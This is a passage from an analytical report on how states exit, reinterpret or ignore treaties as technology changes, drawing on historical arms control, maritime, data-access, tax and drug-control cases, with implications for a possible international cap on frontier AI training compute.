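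It also treats *p* as fixed, but a threat to leave can change the chance of an update. Helfer gives the example of the United States, which filed notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, obtained the changes it wanted in airline liability, and withdrew the notice before it took effect. But parties may disagree about whether an update is needed. If a compute cap has become too loose, the country with the best algorithms gets the most out of each permitted training run, so it has the least reason to vote for a lower cap. Its reluctance reduces *p* for everyone else.

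### How often states leave treaties

Counts of treaty exits are the best available statistics on states acting alone, though they cover only one way of doing so. Helfer assembled records from the United Nations, the International Labour Organization, the Council of Europe and other bodies, and found 1,547 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a state denounced a multilateral treaty (gave formal notice of leaving it) or withdrew from one. States ratified such treaties 32,021 times in the same period, or about 21 times for every exit. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. The exits were concentrated in relatively few agreements, and only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a party.

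Older treaties were more likely to have lost parties. Of the 265 concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, 37 (14 per cent) had lost at least one. Helfer suggests that states may be abandoning treaties that have become outdated. But a treaty from 1947 had more than fifty years to lose a party and a treaty from 2000 only a few, so the pattern could appear even if treaties never became outdated.

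Helfer says that the treaty databases seldom record why a state left, so nobody can calculate from them how often new technology drives states out. Bang-Jensen's dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties registered between 1919 and 2019, with peaks during decolonization and at the end of the Cold War. This timing is weak, indirect evidence that political upheaval accounts for many exits. The dissertation also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, and a cap on frontier training would probably resemble a security agreement most closely.

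Many exits are not hostile. In the International Labour Organization and the IMO, a state that ratifies certain revised conventions must leave the old version, or leaves it automatically, so counts of withdrawals include successful updates. Some foreign ministries also withdraw from treaties that have long had no practical effect. This may help explain why Bang-Jensen finds that Canada and Sweden, both strongly committed to international cooperation, are among the states most prone to leave treaties. The counts also omit much unilateral action, including threats, secret cheating, and most tightening and claiming, which usually don't require a state to leave.

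### What leaving costs

Part of K is the loss of future cooperation, which Schmidt (2023) estimated in *Damaged Relations*. A state that leaves a treaty may already have been cooperating less with its partners, so its exit may not have caused a later fall in cooperation. Schmidt therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The affected group was the treaty's remaining members, and the unaffected group was similar states that never belonged to it.

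The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. Schmidt classified 572 withdrawals as unilateral, meaning one state left while others remained. He focused on the 222 that were the first from their treaty, since one exit can prompt others. For each year, he counted how many treaties a state ratified that the departing state had already joined. He matched treaty members to non-members with a similar record over the previous four years, including their trade and shared treaties with the departing state.

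Over the seven years from the exit, remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties relative to the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members did not change their behaviour. This counts against the common view that a state which leaves a treaty acquires a general reputation for unreliability, because non-members also know about the exit. Schmidt concludes that governments react to their own experience of being let down. Tests that dated the exit two years too early showed no drop, which makes a gradual drift apart a less likely explanation.

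The effect was greater for exits that attracted more public attention. Withdrawals from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, presumably because the remaining members are harmed more directly when a party leaves such a treaty. But only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the evidence is weakest for the treaties most relevant to frontier AI. The estimate also includes trivial withdrawals and omits states that stopped complying without formally withdrawing, both of which probably make the average effect look smaller than the damage from a serious rupture.

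Even so, a government that believed its security was at stake would be unlikely to stay in a treaty for the sake of 29 ratifications over seven years. Other parts of K may matter more. A state that leaves gives up its vote on future changes to the treaty, as Helfer points out, and its leaders may face trouble at home. Levin and Kobayashi (2022), in *The art of uncommitment*, find that leaving an alliance in peacetime would often do American leaders more political harm than good, particularly if experts opposed it widely or the public saw the abandoned country as loyal and similar to their own.

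Leaving a treaty does a state more harm if others follow, because it then loses whatever restraint the treaty still imposed on them. Schmidt cites earlier research in which one departure made further ones more likely. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, considers such cascades unlikely because public support for an agreement largely survives an American exit. This is more reassuring for an agreement such as the Paris climate accord, whose other members can continue without the United States, than for a cap on frontier training. Under a cap, the remaining parties would have to decide whether to accept a limit that no longer bound their strongest competitor.

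## Leaving, reinterpreting or ignoring an agreement

A government that wants to avoid a limit can claim that the text always allowed what it now plans to do, or it can give notice and leave. It can also invoke an escape clause, argue that circumstances have changed, or stop complying. Depending on the route, the other parties may have months to respond or no time at all. Governments have cited new technology to justify most of these routes, though they often had another motive at least as strong.

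### The broad reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Each feared that if the other could shoot down incoming missiles, the other might strike first and then block a weakened retaliation, so they agreed to remain largely undefended. The treaty banned both sides from defending their whole territory against ballistic missiles (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

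In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research effort, soon known as the Strategic Defense Initiative, into lasers and other devices that might destroy missiles in flight, many of them from orbit. As officials had explained Article V until then, the United States could study such weapons but could not test them in space. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed those tests. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, set out the case for this "broad" reading, which ran roughly as follows:

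1. Article II describes an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V therefore bans only those components in space.
2. A laser is not an interceptor missile, a launcher or a radar.
3. Lasers come under a separate text, Agreed Statement D, which The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* printed that month. It concerns future systems "based on other physical principles" and commits the parties to discuss specific limits on them. It restricts deployment but does not mention testing.

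On the traditional reading, Article II defines an ABM system by what it does, and "currently" only introduces the components of 1972. Article V therefore bans an orbiting laser that destroys missiles, because it is an ABM system in space. Sofaer objected that Statement D would be unnecessary if the treaty already covered future devices. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that Statement D was needed for fixed sites on land, where the parties could test new devices but did not want to deploy them without further agreement. The traditional reading seems better because it gives both passages a purpose. The negotiators had foreseen the problem, and Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains the bans on space-based and mobile systems as an attempt to reduce the pressure of technological change.

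The US Senate, which had approved the treaty in 1972 based on what officials told it at the time, resisted the broad reading most effectively. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, studied the records of the negotiation and of the Senate's approval, and told the Senate in March 1987 that they did not support the broad reading. Congress then in effect limited the programme's funding to tests that complied with the traditional reading. In 1988, when the Senate approved another arms treaty with the Soviet Union, it added the condition that presidents must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had jointly understood it at the time of approval.

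From October 1985, the Reagan administration said it would keep the Strategic Defense Initiative within the traditional limits of the ABM Treaty, even though it considered a broader reading legally correct. The Clinton administration dropped the broad reading in 1993, and the United States never put a missile-defence laser into orbit. The reinterpretation therefore proved harmless as much because the technology was immature as because the Senate resisted it. A government whose legislature had no control over its weapons budget would not have faced the same obstacle at home.

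The Soviet Union stretched the treaty too. Article VI required new radars for early warning of missile attack to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built a large radar deep inside Siberia, near Krasnoyarsk, and for years said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The joint commission that handled such complaints could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), though it kept the two governments talking when other channels failed.

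### The American withdrawal

Article XV of the ABM Treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The departing party must describe those events but need not persuade anyone. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Atomic Archive reports that builders began work a few days later on a missile defence site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited. In a public statement that Finke quotes, Bush said that the treaty hindered the development of protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

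The new system used interceptor missiles launched from fixed sites on land, much like the equipment the negotiators had defined in 1972. But engineers now believed they could hit a warhead directly, without the nuclear explosives that interceptors carried in the 1970s, and states outside the treaty were now developing long-range missiles. North Korea had fired one over Japan in 1998. The treaty still worked as intended between Washington and Moscow, but it also prevented a defence against those states.

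Political conditions made it easy for the United States to leave the treaty. The Cold War was over, Bush had campaigned for missile defence, and Russia was poor and weak. Bill Clinton's government had already asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit a limited national defence, and Russia had refused. In terms of the earlier rule for deciding whether to wait or act alone, an update looked almost impossible and the downside of leaving looked small.

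The harm from the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty looked small at first. Russia called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, and the two countries signed another treaty on nuclear reductions before the notice period ended. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia renounced START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences and said the American withdrawal had made them necessary. Russia might have built some of them anyway. But if Putin's account is even partly true, the main harm took more than a decade to appear, and Schmidt's study, which follows relations for seven years after an exit, would miss it.

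### Japan's notice of 1934

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, consider that a primary motive for the treaty was the wish to avoid a costly arms race. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches (*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The United States and Britain could each replace their battleships up to a total of 525,000 tons and Japan up to 315,000, a ratio of five to three.

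Article XXI called for a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider changes that "technical and scientific developments" might require. A party could also ask for a conference at any time if changed circumstances affected its naval security, but amendments needed mutual agreement. The treaty took effect in August 1923 and was to last at least until the end of 1936. After that, it would remain in force until two years after any party gave notice, which would end it for all parties.

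Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Its public explanation began with technology. According to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that week, the Japanese Foreign Office argued that "the extraordinary development of warships, aircraft, and other weapons" had left Japan insecure under unequal limits. In March, the navy minister, Admiral Osumi, similarly told the journalist Gareth Jones that scientific progress and new international developments had made the treaty inadequate (Jones, 1935).

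This argument has some merit. The ratio was based on the assumption that a smaller fleet fighting near home could hold off a larger one that had to cross an ocean. Osumi referred to the "increased mobility" of modern navies. Ships and aircraft with longer ranges made distance a weaker defence, so a ratio that had once been tolerable might no longer be.

But Japan mentioned no technical development in its note to the American government, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. It asked for an end to the ratio system and for the abolition or severe limitation of "aggressive war vessels". The public statement also contains a complaint that the lower ratio damaged national prestige, which would have been just as strong if nobody had improved a ship since 1922. Japanese politics added to the pressure to end the treaty. Police in Tokyo said they had foiled a plot to murder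 several leading figures, and the newspaper report mentions rumours of other plots over the delay in ending the treaty.

Japan gave notice alone after the other powers declined to do so jointly. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), the US secretary of state accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, but rejected equal armaments as the route to equal security. A US State Department telegram from the same weeks described the naval notice as legal, but stated that Japan had acted illegally by violating the Nine-Power Treaty, in which it had promised to respect China's territory. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931. Its government was expansionist and the naval treaty limited its fleet, so the state of naval engineering probably affected its arguments for leaving more than its decision to leave.

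### The escalator clause of 1936

The remaining powers knew that Japan might soon build without limits, so they agreed in advance on how they would respond. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 (reprinted in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) had already allowed a party to enlarge its fleet if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty endangered it, and the other parties could then expand in proportion. At American suggestion, Japan used this clause to keep surplus submarines, and a US State Department record describes the result as satisfactory to all concerned.

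The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936, after Japan had left the conference. The text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains two releases from its limits, the first of which was automatic. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept it by 1 April 1937. The limit rose after Japan refused to accept it.

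Article 25, the "escalator clause", let parties exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it authorized, built or acquired a ship that exceeded them. A party first had to state exactly what it intended and why. The parties then consulted to try to keep any departures small, and after three months each could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

Early in 1938 the three powers heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time magazine reported, and asked Japan whether this was true. Japan refused to say. The clause was weak because it depended on facts about a state that had no duty to disclose them. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought that a different article, on other changes of circumstance, would be legally safer, although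 its text covered only changes to a party's annual building programme. A few days later Hull argued, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, that the parties had no alternative but to accept the reports because Japan refused to supply information.

Hull also warned that the United States might act independently if the talks dragged on, and he wanted no upper limit on the size of ships. American designers had their own reasons to want bigger ships. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the 35,000-ton limit forced compromises between speed, armour and guns, and sketches completed in early 1938 started at just over 49,000 tons.

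The United States formally invoked the clause at the end of March. On 30 June it signed a protocol with Britain and France that raised the limit to 45,000 tons, although it had earlier insisted that it would accept no limit. The navy minister Duff Cooper told the British Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which the parties could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being. The procedure took three months, far less than any of the formal update procedures described earlier.

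The suspicions about Japan were right, but the estimates were too low, as Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a ship of roughly 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. The escalator clause kept some order among the states that still wanted limits, but it could not restrain Japan, which had left. Within fifteen months Britain was at war and had renounced the treaty.

### Iceland and the plea of changed circumstances

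A state with no exit clause, or none that it can use in time, may argue that a fundamental change of circumstances justifies withdrawing from the treaty under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. This argument succeeds only if the change was unforeseen, removes an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot use it to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary, or when the change results from the state's own breach.

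The leading case arose from a dispute over cod. In 1961 Britain accepted Iceland's 12-mile fishing zone. In return, Iceland promised six months' notice of any further extension and agreed that either side could take a dispute about it to the International Court of Justice. Iceland made a similar agreement with West Germany. In 1972 it extended its zone to 50 nautical miles and told both governments that the agreements no longer bound it. In the report's terms, Iceland was claiming new waters and loosening its duty to go to court.

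Iceland's economy depended largely on fish exports, and Iceland argued that new fishing methods had changed its situation since 1961. Trawlers had become larger and more powerful, some could freeze their catch on board and stay at sea for weeks, and electronic equipment located shoals that earlier crews would have missed. The same number of foreign ships could therefore catch far more fish in the same waters each year.

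In February 1973 the Court decided by fourteen votes to one that it could hear Britain's case. Iceland did not appear. The Convention was not yet in force, so the judges treated Article 62 as largely a statement of existing customary law. They then considered whether the change had transformed the obligation Britain was relying on, which was the duty to submit a dispute to the Court. Better trawlers had not made that duty more burdensome, and the two governments had expected exactly this kind of dispute over wider limits when they wrote it. The Court left open whether the new fishing methods might support Iceland's claim to the fish.

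The Court ruled on the fishing itself in July 1974, holding by ten votes to four that Iceland could not enforce the 50-mile limit against Britain, whose boats had long fished there. But it also recognized that Iceland had a preferential right to the stocks because it was unusually dependent on its coastal fisheries, and it told the two governments to negotiate a fair division. West Germany obtained a similar judgment the same day.

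Iceland was winning at sea. Its patrol boats cut the nets of British trawlers, Britain sent frigates to protect them, and an interim agreement in November 1973 limited British catches for two years. In October 1975 Iceland extended its fishing zone again, to 200 miles. More collisions followed, and Iceland broke off diplomatic relations. Its politicians threatened to close the NATO air base at Keflavik, which the alliance used to watch Soviet submarines. In June 1976 Britain accepted a limit of 24 trawlers a day on average for six months, with no right to stay afterwards. Seven months later Britain had its own 200-mile zone, and in 1982 a UN convention made that distance the general rule.

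New technology caused the grievance more clearly here than in the naval or missile cases, but Iceland won for other reasons. It had an air base that its much larger opponent needed, an advantage few small states have. Many coastal states also wanted wider zones for themselves, so although Iceland's legal argument failed in court, the law ended up close to it.

A later judgment makes Article 62 look even less useful for technological change. In 1997 the Court rejected Hungary's attempt to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had relied partly on advances in environmental knowledge, but the Court found that these were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty contained articles designed to accommodate change. A treaty with a good update procedure may therefore be harder to escape on this ground, because the procedure is evidence that the parties expected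 circumstances to change.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Governments at war often ignore a rule without reinterpreting it or withdrawing from it. The 1930 London treaty required submarines attacking merchant ships to follow the rules for surface warships. According to the text NavWeaps reprints, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another vessel was near. This part of the treaty had no expiry date, and the main naval powers, including Germany, reaffirmed the rule in 1936 or soon afterwards.

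The rule suited submarines badly from the start. A submarine had no room for another ship's crew and no sailors to spare to take a captured ship into port. To stop a ship it had to surface, where one hit from a small gun could prevent it from diving again. Compliance became even more dangerous as technology improved, because a merchant captain could report the submarine by radio and aircraft could reach it within hours. Germany had abandoned similar restraints in 1917, so the negotiators of 1930 knew how hard the rule would be to follow.

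Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to these practical difficulties. States held back at first but abandoned their restraint as they fought under the rule. Germany relaxed its orders in stages from the autumn of 1939. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines, which let Germany argue that the ships had become part of the war effort. The United States, which had long championed the rule, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

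States broke the rule on submarine warfare as much for the military benefit as because of the engineering. Japan and Britain both depended on imported food, fuel and raw materials, so sinking merchant ships was among the most effective ways to attack them. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rule, but did not count the violation in his sentence. It cited British orders to sink ships on sight in the waters off Denmark and Norway, and a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz that his submarines had fought the same way in the Pacific. The rule remained law, although its main supporters had all stopped obeying it.

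### Technology or rivalry

New technology usually reaches all the parties to an agreement within a few years, so it cannot by itself explain why one leaves while the others want to stay. Britain and the United States saw the same advances in ships and aircraft as Japan and still preferred a naval treaty. Technology can hurt one party much more than another. Longer ranges threatened a navy that relied on distance, and better trawlers threatened a country that had little to sell except fish. Even then, technology explains only why a party wanted different terms. Whether it negotiated, waited or left depended on what it wanted from its rivals and how much they could harm it.

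The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that a state may leave an agreement even when the technology has changed little. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and complained that American missile defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August. The treaty plainly covered the class of missile at issue, so if the accusation was correct, Russia had cheated on a treaty that still fitted the technology.

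China gave the United States a second reason to leave, because it had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. A country outside the treaty had thus made it a poor fit, but China's missiles mattered so much because the United States had come to see China as its main military rival. The United States first tested a formerly banned type of missile sixteen days after it left. In 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine.

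New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. New weapons were a smaller problem than they might have been, because the treaty had a procedure for discussing new kinds of strategic arms. Russia showed American inspectors a new manoeuvring warhead under its terms in 2019. The relationship between the two countries broke down instead. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. According to Finke, it alleged American violations when it suspended participation. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not agreed on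 a successor when the treaty expired.

Rivalry and technology are hard to separate completely, because rivals pay for much of the technology that later undermines their agreements. Russia's interest in evading missile defences, for example, grew with America's interest in building them. These security disputes are also famous partly because the stakes were so political, so they may understate how often technology alone makes a more obscure treaty not worth keeping. Still, no state in these cases left an agreement with a rival it trusted merely because a limit had gone out of date.

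## National rules that run ahead of international ones

Besides escaping an international limit, a state can claim a right that the rules leave open or tighten its own rules at home. Other governments have copied such measures in some fields and responded with tariff threats in others. Their reactions seem to have affected what happened next more than the strength of the first government's legal argument did.

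### Oil and metals under the sea

In 1945 most governments accepted that a coastal state controlled a narrow belt of sea, commonly three miles wide, and that everyone could use the high seas beyond it. No general treaty settled who owned the oil under the high seas, since nobody had been able to extract it. On 28 September President Harry Truman claimed for the United States the resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. The preamble to *Presidential Proclamation No. 2667* (1945) cites expert opinion that "modern technological progress" had made these resources usable or would soon do so. Two years later, drillers off Louisiana completed the first well out of sight of land.

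Truman gave four reasons for assigning the shelf to the coastal state. He argued that offshore work depends on cooperation and protection from the shore, that the shelf is an extension of the land, that oil pools often extend from the land into the shelf, and that a country must watch activity off its coast for its own safety. Every coastal state could use the same reasons. The proclamation also left the water above the shelf as high seas, so foreign ships could use it as before. On the same day, *Executive Order 9633* (Truman, 1945) put the shelf's resources under the Secretary of the Interior until Congress could legislate.

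Dunlap (2021), in *Truman proclamations*, describes how one maritime claim led to another around the world. Mexico made a claim within weeks, and Saudi Arabia and several Gulf sheikhdoms followed in 1949. Chile and Peru went much further than Truman. They have little continental shelf because the seabed off their coasts drops steeply, so in 1947 they claimed the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, including the fish. They could cite Truman's second proclamation, which asserted a power to set up fishery conservation zones in the high seas. The United States protested, and Peru and Ecuador seized American tuna boats for much of the next three decades. The Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, says that no nation ever challenged the American claims. That may be roughly right about the shelf, but Tran (2021) notes that the proclamation harmed relations with Latin America.

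The claims became treaty law in two stages. In 1951 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that agreed with Truman's thesis but set no definite outer limit, as a committee of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA (1952)) observed. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf set a limit, but a poor one. It gave states rights to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth allowed exploitation, so every improvement in drilling extended those rights. Read literally, the text would eventually have divided the whole ocean floor among coastal states.

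The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 replaced this elastic limit with distances. The shelf now extends at least 200 nautical miles, and further where the continental margin does, usually up to 350. The convention also recognized 200-mile fishing zones like the one Iceland had defended against British trawlers.

No coastal state has a natural claim to the deep seabed beyond the continental shelf. Polymetallic nodules, lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, lie on large parts of the Pacific floor. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and states began negotiating how to share it. Before they had agreed on a treaty, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which let the government license American companies to mine there. The US government treats this mining as a freedom of the high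 seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The Act claimed no sovereignty over the seabed, and Congress meant it to last until a suitable treaty took effect.

Within two years West Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan had similar laws. UNCLOS instead put deep-sea mining under a new International Seabed Authority (ISA), on terms that the United States rejected. In 1994 a further agreement removed most of the terms the industrial countries disliked, such as compulsory transfer of technology. Their laws may have helped them win these changes by showing that they had an alternative, though low metal prices and the end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much. The US Senate never approved even the revised text.

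The International Seabed Authority (ISA) issues contracts for exploration but has not finished its rules for commercial mining (Perkins Coie, *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point*, 2026). This gave the United States an opening to act alone, and much of its motive was rivalry with China. Trump's *Executive Order 14285* (April 2025) cited the need for minerals free of "foreign adversary control", and an accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), lists countering China's influence among the aims. According to Akin's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), the order calls for faster licensing and a study of whether to share the benefits internationally.

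The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries already held ISA exploration contracts, applied that same month for an American permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, then introduced a combined procedure for exploration and mining. The company's new application covers about 65,000 square kilometres, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reported in the spring that NOAA had found the application fully compliant and that the company expected a final decision by the end of March 2027.

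In May NOAA certified a separate exploration application for 122,000 square kilometres. A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., cleared an early stage in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, alleging that NOAA had certified an exploration application without making the relevant studies public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November The Metals Company said it now expected NOAA's decision on its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

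China said in 2025 that the order violated international law, and the ISA's council asked for an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their obligations. UNCLOS has about 170 parties and prohibits them from recognizing rights to minerals acquired outside its rules. This could affect The Metals Company's business, because in 2025 it was relying on a Swiss-based ship operator and a Japanese smelter, and both countries are parties. The United States sees licensing as a claim where no rule binds it, but many of the parties see it as an escape from a limit that binds every country.

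### Evidence on foreign servers

A detective who needs records from another country traditionally asks for them under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The request goes through government ministries in both countries and then usually to a foreign court. This was tolerable when the records were bank statements and few cases needed them. Once most people kept their messages with a few American companies, an ordinary murder investigation in London could depend on a reply from Washington. A White House review group reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. A US law of 1986 generally barred the companies from giving the contents of messages directly to foreign governments.

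American investigators had the opposite difficulty when a company stored data abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for emails in a drug-trafficking case. Microsoft kept them in Dublin and refused to produce them, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve them without leaving the United States. The 1986 law did not clearly cover the dispute, because Congress had passed it before companies routinely stored messages in one country and controlled them from another. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

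The first part of the Act requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. The second part lets the United States make agreements under which investigators in each country can send orders directly to the other's providers. The US attorney general must certify that the partner adequately protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress then has 180 days to object. The partner may use the agreement only for serious crime, and may not target Americans or anyone located in the United States.

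Britain signed the first agreement in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. Australia signed the second in 2021, and it took effect in January 2024. The US Justice Department counted about 20,000 British requests to American providers in the British agreement's first two years, and only a few dozen American requests to British providers. That imbalance explains why the United States could largely dictate the terms. Britain had asserted in 2014 that its own warrants applied to foreign providers, but this was of limited use while American law forbade the companies to comply.

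The European Union proposed its own law within weeks of the CLOUD Act and adopted it in 2023, to apply from August 2026. Providers that offer services in the Union must normally produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, wherever they store it. China reacted in October 2018 by prohibiting organizations and individuals on its territory from giving evidence to foreign prosecutors without permission. A company active in both the United States and China can therefore face an American order to hand over data that China forbids it to release. Members of the Council of Europe opened a protocol on direct cooperation with providers for signature in May 2022, but three years later it still lacked the five ratifications it needed to enter into force. So far the common rules are mainly bilateral agreements and the EU's internal law.

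### Taxing companies that have no local office

Most tax treaties derive from models the League of Nations drew up in the 1920s. Under them, a country may generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as a factory or an office. A search engine or an online marketplace can earn a great deal from French users with hardly any premises in France. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide tax in 2018, but tax measures need unanimity, and Ireland and some Nordic members opposed it.

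In July 2019 France went ahead with a 3 per cent tax on revenue from online marketplaces and targeted advertising, for companies with digital revenue above €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. India had introduced a levy on online advertising in 2016, but the French tax provoked a larger dispute. The French government taxed revenue because the treaties restrict taxes on profit, and the result is crude. A company that makes 30 cents of profit on each euro of revenue loses 10 per cent of that profit to the tax, one that makes 10 cents loses 30 per cent, and one that makes a loss still has to pay.

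Most of the companies subject to the French tax were American. The US government investigated under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. In December 2019 it proposed tariffs of up to 100 per cent on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne and cheese. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and France put off collecting the tax for most of 2020. The United States later announced a 25 per cent tariff on a smaller list of goods but suspended it before importers had to pay. Britain, Italy, Spain, Austria and Turkey brought in similar taxes despite the threat of tariffs.

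In October 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a two-part deal through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under the first part, the countries where customers live could tax a quarter of a very large company's profit above 10 per cent of its revenue. A company with revenue of €100 billion and profit of €30 billion would have €20 billion above that threshold, so those countries could tax €5 billion of its profit. In return, governments would abolish their digital services taxes. The second part set a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals.

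Dozens of countries have since enacted the minimum tax. The first part required a new treaty, which never took effect. The treaty could not enter into force without the United States, because its rules gave so much weight to the country where the companies have their headquarters. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, describe an agreement between the United States and the G7 that generally accepts American rules as equivalent to the minimum tax. They also note that the United States has used tariffs and the threat of a retaliatory tax to discourage digital services taxes.

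Canada agreed to drop its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A year later Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on countries that impose such taxes, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, though Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the targets as EU members planning new ones. At the end of October 2026 the countries in the OECD's tax forum asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy (Pinner, 2026, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). Some governments are also pursuing a tax convention at the United Nations, and in August several supported an obligation to renegotiate existing tax treaties to match it (Law360, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*).

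### Drugs that chemists redesign

The UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 control drugs mainly by naming them. To add one, a government or the World Health Organization (WHO) proposes it, WHO experts review the evidence of harm, and a commission of 53 states votes. A chemist can avoid the lists by slightly changing a banned molecule. In January 2009 Germany banned JWH-018, a synthetic compound that imitates the effects of cannabis. Shops had been selling it in a herbal mixture called Spice. Within weeks a closely related compound, JWH-073, had replaced it. The UN commission did not list JWH-018 until 2015. By 2024 governments had reported more than 1,200 new psychoactive substances to the UN, which had controlled fewer than a hundred of them.

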